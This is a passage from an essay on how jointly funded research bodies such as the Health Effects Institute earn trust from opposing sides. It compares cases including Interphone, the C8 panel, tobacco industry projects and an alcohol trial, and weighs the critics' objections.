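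Researchers can be just as hard to convince. Interphone, an international study of phones and tumours, received money from two phone industry associations through the International Union against Cancer. Its protocol, quoted in *Mobile phones and head tumours*, barred funders from learning the results more than seven days before publication. *Cellular Phone Use and Risk of Tumors*, a later review, still counted Interphone as partly industry-funded and listed the funding among the possible reasons it found lower risks than a rival group did. Another was that interviewers knew which participants had tumours, which could easily matter more than the money.

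Interphone's researchers were also less separate from the phone companies than the protocol suggests, because some of them got company money by other routes. One route in Canada, according to *Diagnostic radiological examinations and risk of intracranial tumours in adults*, was a university–industry grant with its own rules on independence.

### Trust in the wrong body

A body can also win trust that it hasn't earned. In 2017 the tobacco company Philip Morris International set up the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and pledged it $1 billion over 12 years. *The UK public's trust in tobacco industry involvement in science* reports a survey that recruited 1,580 people and asked each about one of three organisations. On a seven-point scale, the charity Cancer Research UK scored 5.79, the foundation 5.04 and Philip Morris 4.66.

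People who rated the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World trusted its honesty and its findings less once they learned who paid for it, though their view of its scientists' competence hardly changed. The foundation has said that it closely follows a published set of criteria for using tobacco money in research. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs* reports that the people who wrote the criteria say it does not.

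Public trust is therefore a poor measure of independence. In any case, the Health Effects Institute mainly has to persuade EPA officials, engine makers, their lawyers and eventually judges, who know how it works and often have a motive to find fault with it.

### Why two opposed masters might help

Guston and colleagues explain the institute's position with principal-agent theory, in which people (principals) delegate work to someone else (an agent). Because a principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does, it offers incentives and monitors the agent. A boundary organisation has principals in both science and politics. The institute's political principals are opponents, and each watches for favours to the other.

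In theory, such a body should also produce "boundary objects", which people on different sides can use for their own purposes without first agreeing with each other. A patent, for instance, can prove to scientists that someone was first with an idea, and to politicians that public research money is producing results. The reanalysis of the Six Cities and cancer society studies worked similarly, since both sides could cite it.

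David Cash, one of the workshop's participants, found the same arrangement among farmers who were draining an aquifer under the American High Plains. He and his colleagues interviewed more than 80 people and surveyed 220 county agricultural agents. The agents work for state colleges, but an elected local committee helps set their priorities and can recommend firing them. With the agents' help, farmers and scientists produced crop and groundwater models that neither group could have made both useful and believable alone. This was an easier case than car exhaust, because the farmers had little reason to think the scientists were working against them.

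In 2003 Cash, William Clark and others proposed a more general test. They argued that research is most likely to influence decisions when the people involved find it credible (scientifically sound), relevant to the choice they face, and legitimate (produced fairly, with respect for opposing views). Improving one of these can weaken another. For instance, the National Academy's advice that the institute move closer to its sponsors could have made its work more relevant to them but less legitimate to everyone else.

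The three-part test helps diagnose trouble but does not predict much, because when a body fails, one can nearly always say afterwards that somebody found it illegitimate. Guston's theory is easier to prove wrong, since it predicts that a body will drift if the parties it answers to stop disagreeing. The cancelled alcohol trial fits this prediction well, because the government officials and the drinks companies both hoped to show that moderate drinking was good for the heart.

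### Who decides where science ends?

Both theories treat science and policy as separate, with a border between them. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, argues that people negotiate where that border lies. *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (Jasanoff, 1992) traces this negotiation at the agency.

When President Nixon created EPA in 1970, he gave it the task of cleaning up pollution that people could see and measure. Congress soon asked it to prevent future harm as well. In 1976 a federal court told EPA, in the case about lead in petrol, that it need not wait for "95% certainties". By the 1980s the agency was dealing with hundreds of pollutants for which nobody could identify a safe level. It often had to choose a method, such as a way to measure asbestos fibres in a building's air, before scientists had agreed on one.

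EPA had to settle such questions in public hearings, where its opponents could attack every choice, while researchers in an ordinary laboratory science settle them among themselves over time. Jasanoff argues that the agency came to defend its science more by pointing to proper procedure than by showing that its facts were true. But the public still wanted facts untouched by politics, which EPA could not supply.

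If she is right, the Health Effects Institute's committees and audits both protect science from politics and set terms, accepted by EPA and the engine makers, for deciding what counts as a scientific answer. The C8 settlement also set such terms by fixing a standard of proof in advance.

This account also explains why people who took no part in the bargain often reject its results. The critics of "secret science", for example, had never agreed that a chosen team could check the records on everyone's behalf.

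Trust depends on more than procedure. Krewski's team could have found that the link between particles and deaths disappeared once it corrected the errors in the data, and no agreement between EPA and industry could have prevented that.

### Which ingredients matter?

A dash in the table marks a point that accounts of the case leave open.

| Case | Who paid | Who picked the experts | Who picked the questions | Who had the data | Duty to publish | Did the answer bind the parties? |
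|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | EPA and engine makers | A board that both sides accept | Outside committee, after asking sponsors | Investigators; the institute can demand it | Yes, all results | No |
| US power lines | Government and private companies | Federal agencies | Federal agencies, after workshops with utilities | – | No full report required for the biology | No |
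| UK mobile phones | Government and phone companies | – | Independent committee | – | – | No |
| Gulf oil spill | BP | A scientist whom BP had approached | Independent board, within themes BP approved | – | – | No |
| Breast implants | Federal courts and the parties | Selectors whom the judge appointed | The judge | Published studies | Report went to both sides | No |
| C8 | DuPont | Both sides together | The settlement | The panel | Yes, for each disease | Yes |
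| Tobacco "special projects" | Cigarette companies | Companies and their lawyers | Companies and their lawyers | Lawyers could keep it secret | No | No |
| German car makers' group | Car makers and Bosch | The group | The group | The group | No | No |
| Alcohol trial | NIH and drinks companies | NIH staff | Staff and researchers, in talks with the companies | – | – | No |
| 2020 Facebook study | Meta | Two academics recruited the rest | Academics and Meta | Meta | Academics had the final say | No |
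| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and donors | – | UK AISI and its advisers | AI companies control their own models | Varies with the funder | No |

Joint funding is neither necessary nor sufficient for all sides to trust a research body. DuPont alone paid for the C8 panel, which linked the company's chemical to six diseases. Residents near DuPont's plant did not need to share the cost to trust the panel, because they had an equal say in choosing the scientists. The alcohol trial collapsed even though government and industry both paid for it.

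Outside experts are not enough either. The tobacco companies bypassed the council's scientific board on sensitive projects, and NIH staff dealt directly with the drinks companies even though a charity stood between them. Unlike these two bodies, the institute has only one route by which a study can get money.

The breast implant panel shows that a panel can change a dispute without persuading the losing side. Most of the women's lawyers rejected its work, but judges believed it. That may be enough where a judge or regulator has the power to decide. The institute has no such power behind it, so it depends more on the consent of all sides.

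Full public access to the data seems to matter less than access for a reviewer the critics can accept. Krewski's team settled most of the argument over the Six Cities records without making them public. No outsider had enough access to Facebook's data to do the same.

The duty to publish has the best record. None of the failures in the table clearly had one, and its absence allowed the German car makers to leave their monkey experiment unpublished. Oostrom's work on drug trials gives a separate reason to think the duty matters. Binding the parties in advance is powerful too, but the Roundup case suggests that both sides will rarely agree to it and that judges will rarely allow it.

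A record of publishing findings that disappoint each funder probably does a lot to earn trust, but nobody can design that record in advance. The Health Effects Institute built one with its 2015 diesel report and its corrected estimates of daily deaths, while Britain's phone programme never had occasion to. A new body has to rely on the reputation of someone people already trust, as the institute did with Archibald Cox.

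These eleven well-known cases differ in many ways besides their rules, so although they can show that an ingredient of trust is not enough by itself, they cannot show how much each one contributes.

### What critics say about the model

Sponsors who cannot change a study's findings may still decide what gets studied. The International Life Sciences Institute, a research body supported by food companies, let those companies earmark money for particular projects. Coca-Cola gave $325,000 for one initiative in 2014 and $350,000 in 2015, according to *Pushing partnerships*. An alcohol researcher quoted in *Alcohol industry involvement in science* described the danger of working with industry as "not being quite sure whose agenda you are working to".

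Core funding is the best defence, though less of EPA's money for the Health Effects Institute now comes in that form.

Research can also become a reason to delay action. The tobacco companies called for more research for decades, and a sincere body may have the same effect if a regulator feels unable to act until the body reports. The cases partly support this worry. EPA limited fine particles and diesel exhaust without waiting for the institute to settle the science, but residents near DuPont's plant had to wait up to seven years before they could sue. A firm deadline would limit the delay but leave the panel with less evidence.

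Communities have a more basic complaint, which is that engine makers approve the institute's directors but the people who breathe the exhaust have no such role. EPA is supposed to represent the public, but that became harder to believe in November 2025, when the agency, which had once fought for tighter limits, asked a court to strike down its own. When the agency changes sides, it also removes the opposition between government and industry that, in Guston's theory, keeps the institute neutral.

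Giving community or environmental groups a vote on the board would help with both problems. It might also please the public a little, since the non-governmental organisation was the only partner that reliably raised the fairness score in experiments by Besley and colleagues. But it would give a third party the power to veto directors, and car makers might be less willing to fund the institute. The institute has so far chosen an advisory council, where communities can give their views but have no veto.

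The hardest objection to answer is that such bodies may arise only where both sides already want to know the truth, or at least want the argument to end. EPA and the car makers each had something to gain in 1980, as did DuPont and its neighbours in 2005. The tobacco companies, which gained from doubt, set up a different kind of body. If such bodies succeed because both sides are willing, copying the institute's rules would achieve little in a dispute where one side profits from confusion.

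There is much truth in this, but a company's willingness can change. Car makers in the early 1970s had little reason to pay for research that EPA would trust. The burden of proof in the 1977 law gave them a reason, and the C8 lawsuit did much the same for DuPont. The companies agreed to fund research they could not control only after the law or the lawsuit had made not knowing the answers a problem for them.
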